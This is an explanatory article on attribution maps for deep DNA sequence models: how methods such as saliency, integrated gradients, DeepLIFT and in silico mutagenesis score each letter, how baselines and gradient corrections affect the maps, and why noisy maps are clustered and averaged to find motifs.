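# Attribution Maps for Deep Sequence Models and the Clustering of Noisy Maps

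## What an attribution map of a sequence shows

A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered string of symbols, such as the letters of DNA or the words of a sentence. An attribution map is a table of scores that estimate how much each position of one input contributed to one output of the model. Researchers compute these maps because a network may predict very well where a protein binds DNA, yet people cannot tell which letters matter by reading its parameters, which often number in the millions. The maps are often noisy, so researchers commonly sort many maps, or short pieces cut out of them, into groups of similar ones and read the average of each group. This practice is most developed in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA sequence controls the activity of genes.

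### From letters to a table of scores

For example, a model built for one protein might take a stretch of 200 DNA letters (A, C, G or T) as input and output the estimated probability that the protein binds somewhere in that stretch. Researchers train the model on stretches labelled by whether an experiment in living cells found the protein there. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the model on stretches not used in training.

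Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, call models of this family sequence-to-function models. Many of them now output a curve of measurements along the DNA instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Attribution methods explain one number at a time, so the user first has to reduce the curve to a single number. Nagai and colleagues warn that how the user does this can strongly change the map.

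A network computes with numbers, so the letters must first be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding writes each letter as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: A = (1,0,0,0), C = (0,1,0,0), G = (0,0,1,0), T = (0,0,0,1). Numbering the letters 1 to 4 instead would impose an order that DNA does not have. A 200-letter DNA input becomes a table of 200 rows and 4 columns. In general, the table has *L* rows, one for each position, and one column for each symbol in the alphabet. The number of columns, usually written *A*, is 4 for DNA and RNA, 20 for proteins, and many thousands for text.

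An attribution map has the same *L* by *A* shape as the input, with a score in every cell. At each position, the score for the letter present in the sequence estimates what that letter contributed, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The other three scores in the row estimate the effect each of the other letters would have had there. In silico mutagenesis, the easiest method to picture, changes one letter at a time, runs the model again and records the change in the output. For 200 letters that takes 600 extra predictions, three for each position. Gradient-based methods instead use the derivatives of the output with respect to the 800 input entries. With any method, a map applies to one model, one input and one output, so it is not a general description of the protein or the model.

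Nobody reads 800 numbers comfortably, and biologists draw them as a sequence logo, a row of letters of varying height. The logo is older than the maps. Schneider and Stephens (1990), in *Sequence logos*, devised it to summarise many aligned sequences, for instance all the known binding sites of one protein. At each position they stacked the letters, the most common on top, made each letter's height proportional to its frequency, and scaled the whole stack to the information at that position. For DNA the information, apart from a correction for small samples, is

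2 + Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits,

where *p* is the share of each letter and the sum runs over the four letters. A position that always holds G gets 2 bits, one that holds A or T equally often gets 1 bit, and one where all four letters are equally common gets none.

Later software could draw logos without aligned sequences. *Logomaker* (Tareen and Kinney, 2019) introduced a Python package of the same name that draws a logo from any table of positions by characters, including a neural network's importance scores. Logos of attribution maps look almost the same as logos of aligned binding sites and are easy to confuse with them. A tall G in a logo of aligned sites means that nearly all the sites have a G at that position, whereas in a logo of an attribution map it means that this one G, in this one sequence, received a high score.

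### Motifs, and why people look for them

Biologists hope to see a motif in the logo, which is a short recurring sequence pattern, typically one that a protein recognises and binds. The proteins of most interest are transcription factors, which attach to DNA and increase or decrease the activity of genes. One family of them binds sites built around the letters GATA. The standard models of human motifs are typically 8 to 14 letters long, and many positions can hold any of several letters, according to *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding* (Jolma, Hernandez-Corchado and colleagues, 2026).

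Motifs connect DNA to the proteins that act on it, but the catalogue of known motifs is incomplete. A 2018 survey found no established motif for more than a quarter of the roughly 1,600 human transcription factors. Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, tested 332 of the poorly known factors in more than 4,000 experiments and obtained motifs for 177. Motifs also help interpret genetic variants outside genes, which can act by disrupting a binding site. The team examined 2,260 cases in which a factor preferentially bound one of a person's two versions of a site and the variant strongly disrupted the motif. The motif correctly predicted the preferred version in 1,682 of them, or 74%.

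Finding a motif in a sequence is still weak evidence that it does anything there. An exact four-letter word has about an even chance of appearing somewhere in 200 random letters. A scan of the human genome with a typical motif gives more than a million matches, far more than the number of places the protein occupies. The usual explanations are that transcription factors bind cooperatively and that DNA packaging hides most of the matches. The motif models themselves may also cause part of the surplus. When the GHT-SELEX team exposed bare genomic DNA to 179 purified factors, the sites they found overlapped surprisingly well with the sites occupied in cells. Motif matches overlapped with the occupied sites almost as well once the team had derived and scanned the motifs carefully. Whatever the cause, a plain list of matches is too long. An attribution map singles out the matches on which a prediction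 depends, and it can also reveal patterns that nobody had catalogued.

### A noisy map

Here is an invented map of ten letters. It lists only the scores of the letters actually present, as a logo usually does.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | T | C | A | G | A | T | A | C | G | T |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

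Suppose the protein recognises GATA, which occupies positions 4 to 7. A reader who knows this can just about find the motif, but one who doesn't and picks the four highest scores gets only its G and T, along with a C at position 2 and a G at position 9 that lie outside the motif.

A map is "noisy" when some letters that hardly affect the output get high scores, some that do affect it get low ones, and these errors change from one sequence to the next, even when the sequences are very similar. The causes include rough behaviour of the trained network between and around real sequences. Real maps can be harder to read than this one. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) studied fruit fly enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that boost gene activity. The most active enhancers usually gave clear motifs, but across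 the full range of activity the patterns were often diffuse, or so crowded that it was hard to tell where one binding site ended and the next began.

### The model and the world

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the model depends on. The protein in the cell may depend on different letters, and a perfectly faithful map of a mistaken model will show the mistake. Judging a map by whether a known motif stands out in it therefore confuses the map's faithfulness with the model's correctness.

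An attribution map can look right without being faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A biologist who trusts a map because it contains a well-known motif is judging its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality. They also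 think that strict faithfulness is out of reach because any explanation simplifies the model, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

Attribution maps can describe a model accurately but still mislead about biology, as happened in the development of ChromBPNet, a model of DNA accessibility. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) first trained a simpler network on data from ATAC-seq, an experiment in which the enzyme Tn5 cuts accessible parts of the genome. The network predicted the total number of cuts in a region and, separately, how the cuts were distributed along it. The team computed contribution scores for both outputs on 30,000 sequences, then extracted the high-scoring pieces and clustered them. The scores for the total yielded motifs of well-known transcription factors. Several of the leading patterns from the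 scores for the distribution matched no known factor and closely resembled the sequences Tn5 prefers to cut.

The maps correctly showed what the network had learned, which is that the positions of the cuts depend on the enzyme's sequence preference. It would have been a mistake to add those patterns to a list of transcription factor motifs. More data of the same kind could not have helped, because Tn5 had cut the DNA in every sequence. Pampari and colleagues instead changed the training. They fitted a separate model to regions without transcription factor binding, where there is little to learn except the enzyme's preference, and used it to remove that preference from what the main model had to learn. RBPNet, a model of protein binding to RNA described in *Towards in silico CLIP-seq*, has separate outputs for the protein-specific signal and for a control, so its users can compute a map for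 each and see which letters drive the background.

How much a gap between model and world matters depends on what the scores are for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares a scoring method that credits only the inputs a model uses with one that also credits inputs correlated with them. Chen and colleagues first took a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the first method, which is the one a refused applicant needs because the bank will apply the same model again. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the second method recovered more of the 40 genes. Scores that are less true to a model can therefore be a better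 guide to the world, at least when the model has chosen arbitrarily among inputs that carry the same information. Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit by training a different kind of model, without changing the scoring method.

### Grouping and averaging

Clustering sorts items into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. For attribution maps, the items are either whole maps or seqlets, which are short high-scoring stretches cut out of the maps. Averaging the items in a group position by position gives a cluster-averaged map. The grouping has to come first because averaging maps with different motifs in different places would blur the motifs. Within a group, averaging partly cancels errors that vary independently from map to map. The typical size of the remaining error is divided by the square root of the number of maps, so it falls to a half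 with four maps and to a tenth with a hundred.

Suppose the ten letters above are part of a longer sequence, and three variants of that sequence fall into the same cluster. The variants differ from it only outside the ten letters. Map 1 is the one already shown.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | T | C | A | G | A | T | A | C | G | T |
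| Map 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Map 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Map 3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Map 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

GATA now stands out clearly, and the stray C at position 2 has almost vanished, but the score of the G at position 9 has not changed. The average would look the same under any of three explanations. The protein may prefer a G there. The model may depend on that G only because an enzyme in the experiment favoured it, as with Tn5. Or the model may hardly depend on it, and the attribution method puts a score there every time.

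This concern no longer affects only specialists, because motifs obtained by clustering have entered the standard reference works. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) describes a new collection in JASPAR, an open database of transcription factor motifs. To build it, the curators trained 1,259 models on binding experiments, clustered the models' contribution scores into motifs, and clustered those motifs again for each factor. This produced 353 patterns for 240 factors. The database gives each pattern both as a table of letter frequencies and as a contribution weight matrix, which holds averaged scores in place of frequencies. The curators also required support from motifs measured in the laboratory, and they acknowledge that this makes the new collection dependent on the old kind of evidence. Where no such measurement exists, researchers have only the clean average,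 which raises the question of what they learn by grouping and averaging noisy maps.

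## Choosing an attribution method and computing the maps

Before clustering the maps, researchers choose which number to explain, which formula to apply to it and, for most formulas, what to compare the input with. They usually make the same choices for every map, so averaging the maps cannot correct a bad choice.

### The number to explain

A yes-or-no classifier usually ends with a sigmoid function, which converts a number called the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends explaining the logit rather than the probability. In the paper's example, the logit is the sum of two inputs, and the baseline sets both to zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. Inputs of 50 and 0 raise the probability to very nearly 1, and explaining that probability gives them scores of 0.5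 and 0. Inputs of 100 and 100 also raise it to very nearly 1, but each scores 0.25, so the first input's score is halved even though the input doubled. Such scores are hard to compare between sequences, and clustering depends on those comparisons.

Models that predict a profile, a curve of measurements along the DNA, need a further step. BPNet and its relatives output the logarithm of the total number of reads in a region (a read is one DNA fragment that the experiment counted). They also output a logit for every position, from which they calculate the share of the reads that falls there. Users can explain the total directly. For the shares they commonly reduce all the logits to one number, a weighted average with the mean taken out, as BPReveal's *PISA*, a documentation page for a package of such models, describes it:

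Σ *p*ⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *z̄*).

Here *z*ⱼ is the logit at position *j*, *z̄* is the mean of the logits, and *p*ⱼ is the predicted share. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the logits, which has no effect on the predicted shares. The weights give most influence to the peaks of the profile.

The map of the total and the map of the shares can look very different for the same model and the same DNA, as they did in the development of ChromBPNet. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (2026), McAnany, Weilert and colleagues trained a model of DNA accessibility on ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos and examined one well-studied enhancer. Their *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* (2026) shows the maps side by side. Before correction, Tn5's preferences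 again affected mainly the map of the shares, and the map of the total clearly showed three binding sites for Zelda, a protein that opens up packaged DNA.

The map of the total can also miss changes in the shape of the accessibility profile. At a stretch of repeated CA in the same enhancer, the model predicted a dip in accessibility about 50 letters wide, with slightly higher accessibility on either side. The two effects cancelled, so the map of the total showed nothing there. The team then replaced 712 such repeats with random letters and ran the model again. The dip and the higher accessibility on either side flattened out, but the total number of reads stayed about the same. The map was correct for the total, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the repeat does nothing.

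The study of fly enhancers by Seitz and colleagues also covered other models, which needed different reductions. For Enformer, which predicts thousands of measurements at once, they added up the predicted accessibility in one type of blood cell over 2,048 letters around an enhancer. For SpliceAI, which predicts where cells cut and rejoin RNA, they took the highest score for one kind of cutting site anywhere in the sequence, so the map explains only the strongest site.

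### One map for each position of the profile

McAnany and colleagues avoid the reduction with PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). They compute a separate attribution map for every position of the predicted profile and put the maps in a matrix. The entry P(*i*→*j*) is the contribution of the letter at position *i* to the logit at position *j*. An entry of 0.3 means the letter multiplies the predicted signal at *j* by *e*^0.3, or about 1.35, before the model rescales the shares to add up to 1.

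In this matrix, the CA repeat appears as negative entries surrounded by positive ones. The matrix also shows how far each motif's effect reaches. In a model of the binding of Nanog, a protein active in mouse stem cells, Nanog's own motifs affected only their immediate surroundings, while a motif for two other proteins, Oct4 and Sox2, raised Nanog binding over a much wider window. This fits known biology, since Oct4 and Sox2 can open packaged DNA and Nanog cannot. Enzyme preferences are also easy to see, because they act within about 10 letters and form a narrow band along the diagonal.

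PISA leaves some ambiguity. It explains each logit as it stands, so an influence that raised all the logits by the same amount would appear in the matrix even though it did not change the predicted shares. PISA is also slow. On one desktop graphics card, it took 77 seconds to process a 2,400-letter region, while the same machine computed ordinary maps for another model at about 28 regions a second. McAnany and colleagues have no mathematical procedure yet for extracting general rules from the matrices, so they clustered ordinary contribution scores when they wanted a list of motifs. PISA is therefore most useful for checking what a reduction has hidden, and most clustering still starts from a single number.

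### Two motifs, either of which is enough

Suppose that a model's output is high if a sequence contains at least one of two motifs. Let *a* be 1 if the first motif is present and 0 if it is absent, let *b* do the same for the second, and let the output be

*f*(*a*,*b*) = min(1, *a* + *b*).

The output is 0 with neither motif and 1 with either or both. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to compare methods. A sequence with both motifs has *a* = *b* = 1.

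A saliency map consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. Near (1,1), the sum *a* + *b* is close to 2, so the output min(1, *a* + *b*) is constant at 1 and both derivatives are 0. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) changes one input at a time. Removing either motif alone leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, so ISM also gives both motifs a score of 0, although removing both together would lower the output from 1 to 0.

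Integrated gradients averages the derivative of the output along a straight line from a baseline, here (0,0), to the actual input, (1,1). The points on the line are (α,α), with α growing from 0 to 1, and the output at each point is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to *a* is 1 until the output reaches its maximum at α = ½, and 0 after that, so its average along the line is ½. The method multiplies this average by the change in *a*, which is 1, and gives the first motif a score of 0.5. The second motif gets 0.5 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1,1) and the output at the baseline.

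The zeros come from saturation, which means that the output has stopped responding to an input because other inputs have already pushed it as far as it will go. They are correct, because no single change affects the output. The halves show how the two motifs share the rise from the baseline. But somebody looking for the motifs will miss them in a saliency map. If every sequence in a cluster contains both motifs, every saliency map will be blank at both, and so will the average.

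### Methods that use the gradient at the input

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the main methods in one notation, and the formulas here mostly follow theirs. The input *x* has entries *x*ᵢ, one for each letter at each position, and *f*(*x*) is the number to explain. The saliency score of an entry is

∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ.

Saliency requires the least computation of any method because a single backward pass yields all the derivatives. Some versions take the absolute value, which hides whether a letter raised or lowered the output. Apart from saturation, saliency's main weakness is that a derivative describes an infinitely small change, while a position in DNA cannot hold slightly more G.

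Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the entry itself:

*x*ᵢ · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by a one-hot input keeps the derivatives of the letters that are present and sets all the others to zero. An early description of DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), treats the result as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the input falls to zero, which is wrong if the output has a threshold. Suppose the output is 0 up to *x* = 10 and then rises as *x* − 10. At *x* = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but the derivative is 1, so the score is 10.1. At *x* = 9.9 the score is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar jump in a network trained on simulated DNA. Scores rose abruptly once a site matched its motif moderately well, then differed little among better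 matches, so weak matches sometimes scored far too high.

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many copies of the input, each with random noise ε added to every entry:

average over ε of ∂*f*(*x* + ε)/∂*x*ᵢ.

With noise added, a letter encoded as (1, 0, 0, 0) might become (0.8, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2). Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed derivatives, though not of their absolute values, is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. Averaging smooths out small-scale roughness in the model but does little about saturation. In the either-motif example, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, only about one noisy copy in 400 falls where the gradient is nonzero, and each motif gets an attribution of about 0.002. Noise of standard deviation 1 would raise that attribution to 0.24, but the noisy inputs would then hardly resemble DNA.

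### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For a baseline *x*′ the score is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, typically between 20 and 300 of them according to Sarpong and Commey, and each point requires one gradient computation. If the computed scores don't add up to the difference in outputs, more points are needed. The method's weakness is that it relies on gradients at unrealistic inputs. Between an all-zero baseline and a real sequence, every position holds a fraction of a letter, such as (0.3,0,0,0). The model was never trained on such inputs, so its gradients there are unconstrained.

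Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with many. It draws a baseline *x*′ and a value of α at random, computes

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ,

and averages over many draws. Each draw costs one gradient computation, and with few draws the scores still vary noticeably from run to run.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, does not follow a path. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records how much each unit inside the network differs between the two. For a unit with a single input it then takes the ratio of the two differences,

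*m* = Δoutput / Δinput,

and calls this the multiplier. It works like a derivative for a large step. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by the same chain rule as derivatives, so one backward pass is enough, and the contribution of an input entry is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline. In the either-motif example, the sum *a* + *b* rises by 2 between baseline and input and the output by 1. The multiplier is ½, and each motif gets 0.5.

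This version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, can give misleading scores when both motifs are necessary. If the output is min(*a*,*b*), where *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1 are the strengths of the two sites, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give 0.9 to the weaker site and nothing to the other. ISM gives 0.9 to each, because removing either site reduces the output to zero, but these scores add up to twice the output. Shrikumar and colleagues devised a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately and gives 0.45 to each site. They tested the rules on simulated 200-letter sequences with a network that had to detect when motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 site a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel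 in the network's last layer corrected this.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes another weakness of DeepLIFT: its scores can depend on how a network performs a calculation. For inputs that are never negative, max(0, *a* − 1 − *b*) and max(0, max(0, *a* − 1) − *b*) are the same function. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives *a* and *b* scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first form but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both forms because it uses only the function's derivatives.

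DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares this extension of DeepLIFT to the extension of integrated gradients to expected gradients. DeepSHAP aims to approximate Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings. To compute them, one adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much the output rises when each input is added, and averages over the orders. In the either-motif example, whichever motif is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so both average 0.5. With 200 positions, there are too many combinations to compute these values exactly.

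BPReveal's documentation lists the guarantees of Shapley values, including that two letters with interchangeable effects get equal scores. These guarantees hold for exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP keeps the guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction, but with the Rescale rule it can still divide credit badly between motifs that are both necessary.

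### Changing the letters themselves

ISM does without gradients and baselines. For position *l* and letter *c*, the score is

*f*(*x* with letter *c* at position *l*) − *f*(*x*).

Every number is the model's response to a real DNA sequence, so the problem of faint letters does not arise. The letter already present scores 0 by definition, so it would have no height in a logo. To fix this, researchers usually subtract the row's average from all four scores. If a position holds A and the changes for C, G and T are −0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, the average including the zero is −0.3, and A ends up with +0.3. Seitz and colleagues centre the rows for every method, which also corrects a source of noise in gradient-based maps.

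ISM takes a lot of computation and can miss whole regions because of saturation. McAnany and colleagues computed PISA matrices for yeast DNA with both DeepSHAP and ISM, using a model that predicted the positions of nucleosomes, the protein spools that cells wrap DNA around. Both methods found the same motif, but ISM showed much less signal in the DNA wrapped around the spool. The team thinks many letters there each have a small effect but matter a good deal together. They recommend against plain gradients, which were quick to compute but gave poor maps.

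### Choosing a baseline

Each letter's contribution is measured relative to a baseline. The simplest baseline is an all-zero table, but it represents having no letter at each position, which is impossible in DNA. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by filling each row with the background frequencies of the letters, for example (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and by averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence.

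Shuffling a sequence keeps its composition but destroys its motifs. A model that predicts higher accessibility for GC-rich DNA does so for the shuffled copies too, so this effect doesn't contribute to the sum of the scores. Individual Gs and Cs can still get positive scores, and As and Ts negative ones, but these scores cancel in the sum.

A plain shuffle changes how often letters stand next to each other. Human DNA contains far fewer CG pairs than its share of Cs and Gs would suggest, so shuffling it creates many new ones, which affect the output of a model sensitive to CG pairs. Many researchers therefore use dinucleotide shuffles, which preserve the number of each pair of neighbouring letters. BPReveal can also preserve the counts of longer words. A short motif can turn up in a shuffled copy by chance, so one copy is not enough. In the either-motif example, if the baseline already contains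 one motif, the output doesn't rise and both scores are 0. If half of the baselines were like this, each motif's average score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Scores for letters that are absent

Gradient times input gives every absent letter a score of zero, as do integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline. Clustering works better with information about the absent letters too. In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe hypothetical scores, which estimate the score each absent letter would get if it were present at a given position. For gradient times input, the hypothetical scores are the gradients.

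For DeepLIFT, the hypothetical score of a letter combines the multipliers of the actual sequence with that letter's difference from the baseline. Suppose a position holds G, the baseline holds A, and the multipliers for A, C, G and T are 0.1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Replacing A with G adds one G and removes one A, so G's score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Likewise, the hypothetical scores are −0.3 for C and 0 for A and T. G's score comes from two entries of the row, those for G and A, and a program can easily go wrong by not crediting their sum to G, the letter that is present.

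Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues compare the result to an autocomplete of the sequence, because it indicates which pattern the network responds to even where the actual site matches it imperfectly. Unlike ISM, the estimate assumes that the multipliers would stay the same after the change.

### From word vectors to one score per token

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with an embedding, a vector that often has several hundred numbers. Gradient methods score each of these numbers, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, so people usually add up the scores within each token. With integrated gradients this preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest the zero vector as the baseline for text. With plain saliency,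 the sum is the slope of the output when all the numbers in the vector increase by the same amount, a change that doesn't correspond to any particular word.

Plain saliency can still do well. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, used models that predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so the sentence with the answer should score highest. They summed the token scores within each sentence. For a question-answering model on their main dataset, the answer sentence scored highest 91% of the time with both saliency and SmoothGrad, and 86% with integrated gradients, compared with 25% for random choice. For a second model, saliency reached 75%, SmoothGrad 61% and integrated gradients 67%. Rychener and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad helped little because summing scores within tokens and sentences already averages out noise. That would explain the tie on the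 first model but not SmoothGrad's lower score on the second. They used only five noisy copies, which may be too few.

### The settings of one published analysis

Seitz and colleagues applied several of these methods to variants of single DNA sequences. The table gives their settings, the computation required for one 249-letter fly enhancer, and the score each motif would get in the either-motif example with the same settings.

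| Method | Setting | Computation for one map | Either-motif score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | none | 1 gradient | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies, standard deviation 0.25 | 50 gradients | about 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | all-zero baseline | 1 gradient per point on the path | 0.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 100 dinucleotide shuffles | 100 comparisons with a baseline | 0.5 if no shuffle contains either motif |
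| ISM | every single-letter change | 747 predictions besides the original | 0 |

The amount of computation matters because they typically mapped 100,000 variants of each sequence. ISM would take about 75 million predictions for one such set, and DeepSHAP, which they used by default, takes 10 million comparisons. The shuffles and the noisy copies are random draws, so the error they add partly averages out within a cluster, but the error from an all-zero baseline does not, because that baseline is the same for every variant.

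## Measuring and reducing noise before clustering

Researchers try to clean attribution maps before clustering them because random errors that differ between maps can put a map in the wrong cluster, and averaging does not remove errors that the maps share. A single line of code removes one kind of noise, while another requires a different model. Researchers have not settled whether some of the apparent noise is actually noise.

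### Gradients that point away from DNA

Each row of a one-hot table has four non-negative entries that add up to 1. The set of all such rows is a flat surface called a simplex. Its corners are the four letters, and a row such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) lies halfway between A and C. A network is trained only on inputs on the simplex, so training doesn't determine how its output changes when an input moves off the simplex, but the gradient still includes that change.

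Take a trained model and add to its output, for one position, the term

2 (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 1).

The term is zero for every DNA sequence, so the old and new models make identical predictions for all of them. But it adds 2 to each of the four derivatives at that position. If the old gradient was (3,1,1,1), the new one is (5,3,3,3), and gradient times input gives an A at that position a score of 5 instead of 3. The extra 2 appears in the map of every sequence, so clustering would not remove it.

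Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient that points off the simplex. The direction perpendicular to the simplex is (1,1,1,1), which becomes

*n* = ½ (1,1,1,1)

when scaled to length 1. The part of a gradient *G* along this direction is (*G*·*n*)*n*. Since *G*·*n* is half the sum of the four derivatives, and *n* contributes another half, every entry of (*G*·*n*)*n* equals a quarter of the sum, which is the mean μ of the four derivatives. What remains after subtraction is

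*G* − μ (1,1,1,1).

The mean is 1.5 for (3,1,1,1) and 3.5 for (5,3,3,3). Subtracting it turns both gradients into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). They should match, since the two models make the same prediction for every DNA sequence. The subtraction keeps the differences between letters, so A still scores 2 more than each of the others. For proteins, the mean is over 20 derivatives instead of four.

The angle between a gradient and the simplex indicates how much of the gradient the correction removes. Its sine is the size of *G*·*n* divided by the length of *G*. For (3,1,1,1), the sine is 3/√12 and the angle is 60 degrees. For (5,3,3,3), the sine is 7/√52 and the angle is about 76 degrees.

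Majdandzic and colleagues measured how common such angles are using synthetic data from an earlier study. The data consisted of 20,000 sequences of 200 letters, with known motifs planted in them. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and the others contained motifs from a background set of 100. The team trained four network designs to tell the classes apart, each 50 times from different random starting weights. In a typical map from the deeper design, gradients were more than 60 degrees off the simplex at 5 to 15% of positions and more than 30 degrees off at 20 to 40%. The figures were similar for networks trained on real protein-binding data. Larger starting weights produced larger angles, which fits the idea that this part of the gradient is largely random because training does little to constrain it.

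The synthetic sequences had motifs at known positions, so the maps could be checked directly. The correction consistently improved saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients. It helped most at positions with large angles, where it strengthened scores inside motifs and weakened stray scores outside them.

Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction because they rarely saw it make a map look worse, though they do not expect too much of it. It removes only the noise that comes from behaviour off the simplex. Its effect on individual maps can be subtle even where the angle is large, and many large angles occur at positions with low scores, where the change is hard to notice. ISM does not need the correction because it never takes the model off the simplex. Training also does little to constrain the slope along the simplex from A to G, because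 real sequences occupy only the corners, and subtracting the mean does not change that slope.

The correction also has to come before the multiplication by the one-hot input. Multiplying first turns the two gradients into (3,0,0,0) and (5,0,0,0), and subtracting the means then leaves A with 2.25 in one map and 3.75 in the other. The correction remains standard, and Nagai and colleagues list it in their 2026 review among the ways to reduce noise in gradient-based maps.

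### Equally accurate models with unequal maps

A gradient is a function's slope at one point, and a function can have almost the right value everywhere even if its slope is wrong. Adding 0.01 sin(1000*x*) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Training rewards accurate values, so it does not prevent such ripples.

They tend to grow late in training, when a network's accuracy on its training data keeps rising but its accuracy on new data levels off. This is called benign overfitting because the predictions do not get worse. However, the function becomes more complicated, and the maps can get worse. In 2024 the developers of SQUID, a method described below, trained a network to recognise binding sites of the human protein GABPA. They computed maps for 100 test sequences using the parameters saved after 11 and after 211 passes through the data. The maps differed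 between the two for all four methods they tried, including saliency maps.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which model will give readable maps. Koo, Qian and colleagues (*Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, 2019) found on synthetic data that deeper networks predicted better but gave less interpretable maps. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (*Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, 2021) used synthetic DNA to test how saliency maps respond to regularisation, which covers training techniques that discourage needlessly complicated functions. They concluded that researchers who want to interpret a model should not choose it by test performance alone.

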